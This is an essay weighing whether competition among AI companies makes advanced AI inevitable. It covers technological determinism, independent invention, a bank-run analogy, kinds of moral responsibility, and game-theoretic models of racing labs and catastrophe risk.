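# Does competition make advanced AI inevitable, and who is responsible for building it?

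## What it means to call advanced AI inevitable

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Much of the literature calls roughly the same thing artificial general intelligence (AGI) and reserves "superintelligence" for AI far beyond any human. Many people who build or fund such systems believe that nobody can stop their arrival, because a rival would overtake any company or country that held back. The inevitability claim is that someone will build advanced AI whatever any person, company or government now chooses. If this is true, there is little point in policies that try to prevent advanced AI, and a builder who could not have changed the outcome seems to bear little responsibility for it.

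### Who builds it

Few organisations can build advanced AI. The research group Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), estimated how much computing power five leading AI developers were using at the end of 2025. Measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta 1 million and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, 0.6 million. All five are American. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware, so the companies that own the chips matter too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at that date, according to Epoch AI.

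Few can afford to build a frontier model. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, and that a single large run will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 chips, the standard unit at the frontier, requires three to five billion dollars of capital. Even fewer firms operate further up the supply chain. Akimitsu's study of market concentration, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that one company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, one does close to 90% of the packaging AI chips need, and three supply essentially all of the high-bandwidth memory. The market for finished models is more open. Akimitsu counts about a dozen providers and finds the market about as concentrated as one split equally among roughly nine firms.

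The blogger Borretti (2026), in *On Inevitability*, puts the number of frontier companies at "de facto two", which is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures. But Borretti's question of how something can be inevitable when so few are able to do it still applies if the number is larger. Having so few companies makes an agreement easier to imagine but does not make one likely. And according to *Sovereign by necessity?*, a determined state can always build a model as capable as last year's.

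### Four claims in one word

In 2019, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the New York Times, "Technology happens because it is possible," deliberately echoing Robert Oppenheimer. The journalist Garrison Lovely quotes the line in the newsletter Obsolete as a Silicon Valley mantra. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He wrote that its creation was probably inevitable from the moment the transistor was invented. If one company does not build it, he argued, others will do so "nearly as fast", and if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. These are separate claims, and a person can accept some of them and reject the rest.

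The mildest version of the claim is that someone will build advanced AI some day. The usual reasoning is that brains are physical systems, that evolution produced them without foresight, and that engineers with enough time should be able to do as well or better. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible, because producing it would require modelling systems that mathematics cannot adequately model. Even if that is true of the human mind, it offers limited comfort, since a machine might do most intellectual work without being a model of a mind. The main problem with the "some day" claim is that little follows from it. Borretti points out that almost anything will happen over a long enough future, including human extinction, and that the fact that something will happen eventually is no reason to do it now.

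A claim that AGI is inevitable is stronger if it includes a date. Borretti suggests attaching a number, so "5-inevitable" means that AGI will arrive within five years whatever anyone does. Short forecasts were no longer unusual by 2026. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. But a forecast that AGI will arrive soon at the present rate of effort doesn't imply that it will arrive soon whatever anyone chooses. Even Amodei thinks the date can change. His January essay proposes slowing the autocracies by a few years by denying them chips and chipmaking equipment. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) discussed how much safety research companies could do with "an extra year or two".

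Another claim is that AI will come in its present form, from these companies and with these risks. The philosophical support for this claim is technological determinism, the view that human choices hardly alter the path of technology. The start-up Mechanize has defended this view in an essay. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) credits determinists for insisting on physical limits and charting the likely paths, but argues that they understate how far institutions and interests steer a technology, and so miss the points at which somebody could have changed its course.

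Karpf, a critic of the industry, and Amodei, one of its leaders, are fairly close on this claim. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, an article aimed at Amodei, Karpf (2026) writes that "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable," because regulation rewards some uses of a technology and punishes others. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, but also holds that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it". In other words, Amodei thinks that no one can prevent AI from arriving but that people can still influence its character.

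Fisher (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, found much the same disagreements in the wider debate over whether AGI will transform society. People disagree about whether non-biological intelligence is possible, what time frame a prediction should cover, and what path technology takes. Fisher concludes that they disagree more about the history and future of technological change than about the machines. None of these three questions is about who could stop the process.

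The remaining claim is that no single actor can stop advanced AI. *Pacing the Frontier* describes each company and each country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Competition directly supports this claim, since a company in a race may well face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Competition supports the other three claims much less, as the example of a bank run shows.

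In a bank run, depositors who fear for their bank rush to withdraw their money. The bank has lent most of it out for long terms, so it has to call in loans early and sell assets at a loss, and the losses can make it fail even if the rumour that started the run was false. The Nobel Prize's *The laureates explained the central role of banks in financial crises* (2022) describes this model, which Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig developed. No single depositor can end the run, and one who leaves money in the bank may lose it. A central bank can end the run by lending the bank cash, and a state can end it by guaranteeing the deposits. On Sunday 12 March 2023, when the authorities had already taken control of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, the Federal Reserve (2023) offered other banks loans of up to a year so that they would not have to sell securities quickly. The same day, the US Treasury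 Secretary approved a plan that protected every depositor at the two failed banks.

So each depositor's helplessness did not settle whether the run would continue, how fast it would go or what would be left afterwards. AI companies may likewise be individually powerless while a law or treaty could halt them, delay them or change who does the building. Their race might not even produce advanced AI, if the sceptics about machine intelligence are right. But AI has no equivalent of the central bank. No institution has authority over the United States and China as the Federal Reserve has over a bank in Ohio, and Amodei's reason for despair in January was the "lack of any meaningful enforcement mechanism". The July signatories agreed that the world does not yet have the tools for a deliberate slowdown, and asked the US government to help develop them. Whether governments can do so is a question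 about politics and engineering that the weakness of any one company does not answer.

### Three kinds of responsibility

"Responsible", like "inevitable", can mean several things. A person may have caused an outcome, may deserve blame for it, or may have a duty to prevent or repair it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* uses two examples to separate cause from blame. A young child can cause harm without meeting the conditions for moral responsibility, and an adult who sets off an explosion by flipping a switch may not be blameworthy if they had no reason to expect it. The duty to prevent or repair harm can fall on someone who neither caused it nor deserves blame for it. In a bank run, depositors together cause the bank to fail, but few people would blame a family for withdrawing its savings, and the duty to step in lies with a central bank that may have done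 nothing to start the panic.

The leaders of AI companies cannot easily plead ignorance if AI causes a disaster. Lovely writes in Obsolete that Altman and the heads of the other top laboratories believe extinction through AI is a real possibility. To escape blame, they would need another defence, and the obvious one is that advanced AI was inevitable.

Inevitability might excuse the people who build advanced AI, because it seems unfair to blame people for what they could not have avoided. If nobody could have acted otherwise, nobody would be to blame for its arrival, just as nobody is to blame for an earthquake. But this principle excuses people only for what they themselves could not avoid. An engineer who cannot prevent advanced AI can still refuse to work on it. Whether refusing makes any difference when a replacement is waiting is a separate question about the engineer's effect on the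 world, not the engineer's freedom to refuse.

Builders can also be blamed for how they build. If the risks depend on the builders' choices, as Amodei says, then a company that skimped on testing is responsible for doing so, even if somebody was bound to build the system. Some duties remain even when an event is completely inevitable: governments cannot prevent hurricanes, but people still expect them to provide levees and warnings. Conversely, a disaster may be avoidable and still leave nobody in particular to blame, if thousands of people each contributed a little to it.

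Industry witnesses at the US Senate's AI hearings of 2023 and 2024 frequently described AI as unavoidable, according to *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026). William Dally of the chip company Nvidia told senators that the genie was already out of the bottle. Senator Richard Blumenthal said of a pause in development, "I don't think it's going to happen." The study interprets belief in inevitability as shaping how senators see their own role and making legislating easier. That may be right, but Blumenthal could also have been making an ordinary political forecast. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says that talk of an unstoppable race to AGI "gives governments an excuse to sit on their hands". O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, accuses AI's builders of spreading the idea that it is inevitable and that only they can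 keep everyone safe.

Anthropic has used the premise differently, to justify its decision to build advanced AI. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, the company reasons that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier. Anthropic is claiming that it chose well given what others were going to do, rather than that it had no choice. This argument works only if it is true, or close to true, that powerful AI is coming whatever Anthropic does.

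The belief that advanced AI is inevitable can be convenient for the people who hold it and still be true. But people can also help make it true by acting on it, much as depositors who believe a baseless rumour can sink a sound bank by withdrawing their money. If every developer speeds up and every legislator stands aside because each expects the others to, the race will look as unstoppable as they all supposed.

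### Five questions for each case

Past technologies offer some evidence on whether that expectation is sound. Restraint means not developing, not using or deliberately delaying a technology that some actor had strong reasons to pursue. It has happened before, and it has also failed. We can compare those cases with AI by asking five questions.

1. How strong was the incentive? Restraint over something that nobody much wanted proves very little. Amodei puts the money at stake in AI at trillions of dollars a year, with military value on top.

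2. How many actors were capable? Two or three can watch one another and bargain, while fifty will struggle to. Borretti thinks the spread of nuclear weapons once looked far more inevitable than AI does now, since Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all wanted the bomb and even North Korea managed to build one, whereas only the United States and China are in the AI race at all.

3. Could rivals see cheating? If nobody can check an agreement, each side has a reason to break it before the other does. AI gives a mixed answer. OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025 came to 1.9 gigawatts by Epoch AI's account, enough power for about 1.5 million American homes, and that is hard to hide. A finished model is software, which, as Dally told the senators, anyone can send across the world at the press of a button.

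4. Was there a substitute? Giving something up costs far less when another product does the same job. Narrower AI systems might deliver part of what people want from advanced AI, but nothing obvious would deliver all of it.

5. How long did restraint last? A delay of any length is compatible with the claim that someone will build the thing some day, so no case can refute that claim. Forty years of restraint would count heavily against anyone who had said it must happen within five.

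## The argument that technology follows a fixed path

The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that makes simulated workplaces, tests and training data for AI models, defend technological determinism more frankly than most. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed the future course of civilisation, at least roughly. They write that humanity is less like the captain of a ship than a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop from reaching the valley floor.

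### The case for a fixed path

The argument starts from the physical constraint that inventions depend on earlier inventions. Nobody could make a telescope before learning to grind lenses, or an electric light before learning to generate electricity. Barnett and colleagues call this web of dependencies the "tech tree" and hold that people discover it rather than design it.

Part of Barnett and colleagues' evidence is that inventors often arrive at the same thing independently at about the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each found the process still used to smelt the world's aluminium. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain seem to have first run their jet engines within a month or so of each other in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. Barnett and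 colleagues think AI fits this pattern. From Nvidia's revenue, they estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained the model in 2022.

Barnett and colleagues also point to civilisations that had no contact with one another. When Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519, Aztec civilisation had developed separately from Europe's for more than 10,000 years. Yet the Aztecs also had irrigated fields, cities laid out in grids, currency, the concept of zero, tax officials and a professional army. Barnett and colleagues compare this to the eyes of vertebrates and of cephalopods such as the octopus, which evolved separately but have a similar camera-like structure. They infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

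Economic incentives explain why societies then adopt what they have discovered. Barnett and colleagues accept that a society can restrain a technology that has a good substitute, and they explain the decline of nuclear power in the United States this way. But they think a society cannot forgo a technology that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage. Their main example is nuclear weapons, but they also cite the Catholic monarchies that failed to control the printing press, Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, which smugglers defeated, and the US government's attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed within five years. They admit that human cloning looks like a real counterexample but discount it because cloning would take decades to give anyone a competitive edge.

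On this view, AI has no substitute because it could raise productivity in almost every field. Companies will prefer machines that replace workers entirely to ones that only help them, because a vacuum cleaner still needs a person to operate it, while a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. Any country that refuses such machines will fall far behind. Barnett and colleagues conclude that full automation will come, and that the only real choice is "whether to hasten this technological revolution ourselves" or wait for others to do it. They favor hastening it, mainly for medical cures and material abundance.

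### What simultaneous invention can show

Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. According to the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010), the two sociologists searched biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. They found five claimants to the steamboat and at least six to the electric railway, and asked whether the electric railway was not inevitable once railways and electric motors existed. Merton (1961), in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, extended the work with an inventory of more than 260 cases, according to You On AI Field Guide's *Multiple Discovery in Science*. Merton came to regard multiple discovery as the normal pattern in science, and discovery by only one person as the exception that needs explaining.

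Critics attacked the 1922 list for being vague about what counts as the same invention, according to INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine. A bigger problem is that a list of coincidences cannot show how common they are. New Things Under the Sun's review of studies on this question, *How common is independent discovery?*, estimates that independent teams duplicate about 2% to 3% of academic papers. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their career, but only 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. The rate for patents is far lower. Between 1998 and 2014, the US patent office issued 1,329 decisions in disputes over who had invented something first, or about 0.02% of the patents from a comparable period.

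These rates give a rough estimate of what happens when somebody drops an idea. If the chance that someone else publishes it is 2% a year, the chance that nobody has published it after 20 years is 0.98 to the power of 20, or about 67%. At 3% a year, it is about 54%. So an ordinary idea could easily remain unpublished for two decades. But this calculation treats all ideas alike, and independent discovery is more common for ideas that people can tell will be important. Advanced AI is plainly one of those. With several rich companies pursuing it, the absence of any one researcher would probably make little difference.

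Even important inventions can take a long time to appear after they become possible, though. The writer Brian Potter, quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, says the scientific and technical ingredients of the maser, the forerunner of the laser, had been in place for decades before the physicist Charles Townes thought of combining them. Sam Altman's 2019 remark that technology happens because it is possible, and Oppenheimer's similar remark about "technically sweet" problems, don't account for this delay. Besides the technology being possible, somebody also has to have the idea, want the result and find the money.

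Merton (1963) pointed out in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many others tried and failed. He argued that if funders support fewer and fewer researchers on a problem, its solution "may become anything but inevitable", at least for a time. Merton was warning against cutting supposedly wasteful duplication in science, but the same reasoning suggests that a policy that reduced the number of teams at the frontier could delay advanced AI without stopping all of them.

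Wars that cut scientists off from each other offer a rough test of whether research follows a fixed path. The First World War largely separated scientists on opposing sides, and New Things Under the Sun describes research that compared the titles of their papers. The two sides' topics became less similar each year until the war ended. Soviet and American mathematicians also diverged during the Cold War. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years when he found in 1990 that Soviet researchers had done a great deal of work on problems of that kind. The two sides had started with much the same knowledge, but they did not follow the same path in the same order.

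Moreover, nobody was trying to stop the telephone. The lists contain only inventions that at least two people wanted and were free to make. They are good evidence that the world did not need Bell in particular, so they support the claim that no single actor can prevent a sought-after invention. But they don't show what happens when governments forbid the work or every capable group gives it up, or that people must use an invention once they have it.

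### The wheel in Mexico

*Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago's reply to the Mechanize founders, published by the Cosmos Institute, disputes the idea that every society arrives at the same solutions. The peoples of ancient Mexico and Central America put wheels on children's toys but built no carts, even though the Maya had raised, surfaced roads, one of them more than sixty miles long. The usual explanation is that the region had no animals suited to pulling carts. Drago is unconvinced, because people can push a wheelbarrow themselves, and because the Incas had llamas but used them to carry loads rather than pull carts.

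A determinist could accept the usual explanation, because a society without oxen faces a different problem from one with them. But accepting it makes determinism a much weaker theory. If local conditions decide whether people use an invention, then laws, taxes and customs, which people can change, may decide it too.

Parallel development is also a poor guide to when a technology will appear. Writing appeared in Mexico more than two thousand years later than in Mesopotamia. The ancient Greeks built a geared device for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and according to Drago nobody made anything as complex until at least the fourteenth century AD. The Aztecs had zero and city grids when Cortés arrived, but not ocean-going ships, steel or gunpowder. Parallel development lends some support to the claim that someone will build advanced AI some day, but almost none to the claim that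 someone must build it within ten years.

### Decisive advantages and substitutes

Drago points out that Barnett and colleagues narrow their claim. They first say that technologies emerge almost spontaneously once the conditions are right. By the time they discuss nuclear power and cloning, they say this only of technologies that bring quick and overwhelming advantages. Drago calls the narrower claim unfalsifiable because whenever a society goes without a technology, a determinist can reply that its advantage cannot have been decisive.

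That is a little unfair, since anyone could test the claim by fixing in advance how large and how quick an advantage must be. Barnett and colleagues do not do this, and the omission matters in the case of cloning. They say that one human generation of restraint on cloning is weak evidence about technologies that bring benefits sooner. They may be right, but they also accept that delaying a technology may be possible, and a delay of one generation in AI would upset nearly every forecast the industry now makes.

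Governments' past failures to control the printing press, the textile machine and the encryption program are less relevant than they look, because these technologies already existed and a workshop or a single programmer could copy them. Stopping something that costs billions from being built in the first place is a different task. Even control over copying has sometimes lasted. A reader on the forum LessWrong gave the example of silk. China kept the secret of making it from spreading westwards from about 100 BC until some time between AD 200 and 600, even though anyone who stole it stood to make a fortune. The penalty for revealing it was reportedly death. The reader acknowledged that secrets were easier to keep then.

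Drago's more constructive argument is that people can create substitutes. Renewable energy once cost far more than coal, and governments and investors funded it until it could compete. Drago wants them to do the same for AI that assists workers and for narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The example shows that deliberate spending can change which technology wins, but it is less clear that these substitutes would be good enough. A solar panel and a coal plant both produce electricity, but an assistant that needs a person beside it does not do the same job as a machine that works alone. Drago also argued in 2025 that assistants were the more useful product at the time, but AI agents have improved greatly since.

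### Few builders, and the same people

Simultaneous invention is strong evidence that technology follows a fixed path when the inventors don't know each other, but frontier AI researchers mostly do. Borretti observes that they keep moving between DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that everyone adopted the same methods in the same years. From 2020 they trained ever larger models on text, then taught the models to follow instructions, and later turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. People who change jobs and read the same papers would probably do this whether or not other paths were possible. The agreement between companies is therefore much weaker evidence than Hall and Héroult's simultaneous invention.

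Borretti puts the cost of advancing the frontier slightly at hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than a lone genius could raise. Boards and investors at a handful of companies in two countries have to keep approving that spending. Those companies depend on an even smaller group of chip suppliers. It is odd to call AI inevitable when it depends on people repeatedly choosing to fund it.

Concentration means that relatively few decisions would have to change for development to stop, and that governments know where to find the people who make those decisions, though it does not show that anyone will stop.

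Drago adds that AI reached its present state through choices that nobody had to make. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, although keeping it secret might have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a non-profit with money from donors who expected no return. It later released ChatGPT, which most of its staff did not expect to succeed. Drago thinks that such choices brought general AI decades closer. That figure is a guess, and a determinist can answer that another laboratory would have done much the same a few years later. The two sides then disagree only about how much later AI would have arrived without those choices, and people who want to slow AI are asking for such a delay.

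### Reading the future in the past

Fisher and John Severini trace much of the belief in an inevitable AI revolution to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge. In 1993 Vinge gave three reasons to expect machines to surpass humanity: technology keeps accelerating, intelligent machines could set off an intelligence explosion, and people would do anything to get there first. The inventor Ray Kurzweil then extended the exponential growth of computer chips into a law covering the whole history of the universe. Altman used the same template in 2021, when he described the future as "unstoppable".

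Kurzweil's chief opponent, Theodore Modis, had supplied much of the data. Modis thought the curve would flatten into an S, as growth under competition usually does. The early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so the data alone could not show who was right. Projecting accelerating growth and fitting S-curves have both produced badly wrong forecasts. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, starting from the doubling of coal production, expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 Modis predicted that internet use would level off at about 72%, but in the United States it has since reached about 92%.

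Fisher and Severini argue that expertise in AI is not expertise in history, and that a confident prediction of inevitability needs both. They do not conclude that the believers are wrong. AI has progressed very quickly since they wrote in January 2025, which favours Kurzweil's side on how fast technology can advance. But this progress has happened under enormous and growing investment, so it isn't evidence of what would happen if the investment stopped.

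### The choice that remains

Mechanize has an obvious interest in the conclusion. Its launch announcement, which *You Better Mechanize* quotes, describes products that "will enable the full automation of the economy", and the founders' essay ends by asking software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". Drago, who co-founded Workshop Labs and so has a rival vision to sell, calls inevitability their best recruiting tactic. On LessWrong, Jan Kulveit suspects that people who stake their careers and fortunes on automation will try hard not to see that they had a choice. Another participant replied that the founders seemed to hold similar views well before they started the company. Fortune reported that all three had worked at Epoch AI. The founders' interest is a reason to check their premises carefully, but it doesn't make those premises false.

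Drago finds it suspicious that people who think an outcome is certain work so hard for it, and compares them to Calvin, who preached predestination and still tried to win converts. Hurrying still makes sense for the founders, because they believe that advanced AI is certain to arrive but that its date can change. But if a start-up can bring the date forward, others can presumably push it back, so the founders' own belief contradicts the claim that advanced AI must arrive within a given number of years.

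Even if automation is inevitable, how it arrives may matter as much as when. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a self-described technological determinist, points out that Britain was always going to lose its empire. Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while India's independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Moving faster leaves a society less time to prepare, so anyone who chooses to hasten automation needs to show that the benefits are worth that risk.

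The founders have a case for speed. Barnett argued on LessWrong that faster AI could bring medical breakthroughs that save billions of lives, in which case each year of delay would mean more deaths. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) predict that full automation will make wages collapse, possibly below what a person needs to survive, but that most people will be much richer. They would live on investments, rent and government payments, much as Qatar's citizens prosper in a country where migrants make up about 94% of the workforce. The founders expect governments to share the wealth because social spending has risen for a century as countries grew richer. Drago replies that governments invest in people partly because they need their work, and that many oil-rich states treat their citizens badly. Whoever is right, the good outcome depends on political choices, which fits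 poorly with the idea that the future is already determined.

Kulveit mainly objects that the determinists treat humanity's present inability to coordinate as permanent. A civilisation that could act deliberately would be able to choose which technologies to develop, and Kulveit thinks humanity has been moving in that direction. A critic in the same discussion called this wishful thinking, arguing that such a change might take 100 to 500 years, while the problem with AI will arrive in 10 to 50. If the critic is right about the timing, any restraint will have to come from today's companies and governments while they compete with one another.

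## Why rivals race, and whether capitalism is the cause

The head of an AI company can believe that the race to advanced AI is dangerous, wish that everyone would slow down, and speed up anyway. Game theorists explain this behaviour with the prisoner's dilemma. In it, the police hold two suspects in separate cells and offer each a shorter sentence for informing on the other. Each does better by informing, whatever the other does, so both inform and spend longer in prison than if both had kept quiet.

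### Two invented firms

An example with invented numbers shows how this could work in AI. Two firms are developing advanced AI, and each can either race or pace. A firm that paces keeps improving its models, but more slowly. Winning is worth 100 to a firm and losing is worth 0. If there is a catastrophe, neither firm gets the prize and each loses L. If both firms pace, each wins half the time and the risk of catastrophe is 5%. If only one races, it wins 90% of the time, but the risk rises to 15%. If both race, each again wins half the time, and the risk is 25%.

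Suppose L is 200. If both firms pace, each can expect 0.95 × 0.5 × 100 − 0.05 × 200, which is 37.5. Similar sums give a firm's expected payoff in the other cases:

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm paces** | 37.5 | −21.5 |
| **Firm races** | 46.5 | −12.5 |

Each firm does better by 9 if it races, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race, and each has an expected payoff of −12.5, which is 50 less than if both had paced. A firm that dropped out while its rival kept racing would do even worse, with an expected payoff of −30, because it would have no chance of the prize and would still face the 15% risk.

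The result depends on L, the amount each firm would lose in a catastrophe. Whatever its rival does, a firm that races raises its expected winnings by 29 and the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points, which adds a tenth of L to its expected losses. Racing is therefore the better choice only if L is below 290. Above that, each firm does better to pace even if the other races, and the dilemma disappears.

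Beliefs about probability matter too. If L stays at 200 but the firms think each racer adds 14 percentage points to the risk instead of ten, racing is no longer worthwhile. Real estimates differ by far more. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%, and a scenario in which developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. These figures measure somewhat different things, but they differ enough that two sensible executives could disagree about which game they are in.

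So evidence about the dangers of AI could change the outcome without any change in the market, but only if it persuades both firms. If only one comes to believe that L is 300, it will pace while the other races and probably wins.

L also includes only the firm's own losses. A disaster that killed millions of people would harm the world far more than it could harm the company, which can't lose more than it owns. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that well-designed liability would deter companies from releasing unsafe systems, in effect by raising L. Nobody could sue after human extinction, but the paper argues that liability would still discourage companies from risking it, because they can't tell beforehand whether a failure would be survivable and might have to pay for a lesser disaster.

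*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, argues that at higher levels of risk the race is a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone, and each wants to hunt the stag only if the other will. If winning is worth W and doom costs D, the race becomes a stag hunt when the probability of doom exceeds W/(W + D). Somebody who thinks doom is nine times as bad as winning is good should want to pause at any risk above 10%, if the other side pauses too.

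In the invented example, the second racer adds another ten points of risk, but in the essay's model, joining a race already under way adds none, because only the winner's AI can cause doom. Without those ten points, the two firms would also be in a stag hunt whenever L was above 290, where each would pace if it trusted the other to pace and race if it did not. Whether one company should slow down alone therefore depends partly on how much risk a second racer adds, which is a fact about the technology that can't be worked out from game theory.

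The essay also gives a mutual pause a value of zero, so nobody loses by waiting. One reader objected that fast progress could decide whether an individual leader dies of old age or lives more or less forever. A leader who thinks so has a much larger W, and may see a pause as a death sentence even if it looks obviously sensible to others.

### Racing to the precipice

In the invented example, the firms either race or pace. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random from between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds AI first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

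A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with skimping on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing only its own. In one case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth se. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). If that value is more than 1, the equilibrium is complete safety.

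When μ and the enmity e both equal 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. Halving the enmity lowers the risk to 60% for five teams and to zero for two.

If each of the two hostile teams learns its own capability, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a team that knows it is weak compensates by taking fewer precautions. The chance is also 67% if both teams know each other's capability as well as their own. The leading team can then take only the precautions its lead allows, which are very few if the runner-up is close behind.

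Adding teams usually raises the risk in this model. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take chances, and a weak team is less likely to win in a larger field. Armstrong and colleagues still think the most useful way to influence the number of teams would be to encourage them to merge.

These results depend on strong assumptions. Each team chooses only once, so no team can respond to a rival's recklessness or reward its restraint. Precautions always set a team back in the race, and only the winner's precautions matter. The results also require some enmity between teams, because if e were zero, every team would choose complete safety no matter how many teams there were.

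### More firms or fewer

A chip can't train a stronger model and run safety tests at the same time. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. In their model, when more firms share the same total resources, a larger share goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

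They also find a critical market size above which the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative for a firm, yet the firms still race. In a 2026 article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, Wioletta Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". The invented firms are in this position, since racing gives them −12.5 and quitting gives them −30.

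The critical size matters for chip policy. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer. If the number of firms is below the critical size, they put enough of the extra resources into safety to make doom less likely, but above it the extra resources make doom more likely. Restricting computing power could therefore backfire in an industry with few firms. It is hard to say whether today's handful of frontier companies is above or below the critical size, because that depends on how large the risk is, and the companies disagree about that.

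Mattias Polborn, one of the three economists, had reached almost the opposite conclusion about the number of players a year earlier. In his model, from *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), each player decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful, but past some unknown point they cause a catastrophe. Only the loosest player's choice affects the risk, so no player has a reason to be stricter than the others, and they all end up choosing the same level. How reckless that level can be depends on the player who most wants to win.

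Two rivals are the worst case in that model, because a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins in a larger field. The incentive to loosen restrictions contains the factor (n − 1)/n², which is 0.25 for two players and 0.16 for five. This result holds only if the prize is smaller than the loss from a catastrophe. By Polborn's formula, three rivals become more dangerous than two once the prize exceeds that loss.

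Gan agrees with the later paper. In Gan's model, every lab has its own computing power, and each additional rival makes every lab race harder. The chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. So whether breaking up the industry would make AI safer depends on whether a new firm would divide a fixed pool of chips, bring its own chips, or merely reduce everybody's chance of winning. People who call for more or less competition in AI should say which of these they expect.

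*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that companies release AI too early when the first to market gains a lasting advantage, and that this is more likely when their systems are similar. But rivalry can also make a company wait, so that its rivals find out what goes wrong. This reason to wait applies better to releasing a product than to the race for advanced AI, where being late could mean losing for good.

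### Repetition, rules and shared ownership

The prisoner's dilemma looks hopeless partly because the prisoners meet only once. Suppose the two invented firms faced the same choice with every new generation of models. A firm that broke an understanding to pace development would gain 9 once, but it would lose 50 in every later round if its rival raced from then on. It would therefore keep to the understanding as long as it cared about the next round at least about 15% as much as the present one. This calculation assumes that both firms survive any catastrophe and that no single round permanently decides who leads.

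*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) drops the first of those assumptions. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from zero to full speed, while safety research advances at a fixed rate g, which is slower than full speed. A disaster is possible only once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research. Beyond that point it can happen at any time, and it permanently ends both firms' profits.

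The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is compared with how profitable it is. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If the danger is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing. If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unrestrained racing is not. Between these thresholds, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Faster safety research and more patient owners both favour pacing.

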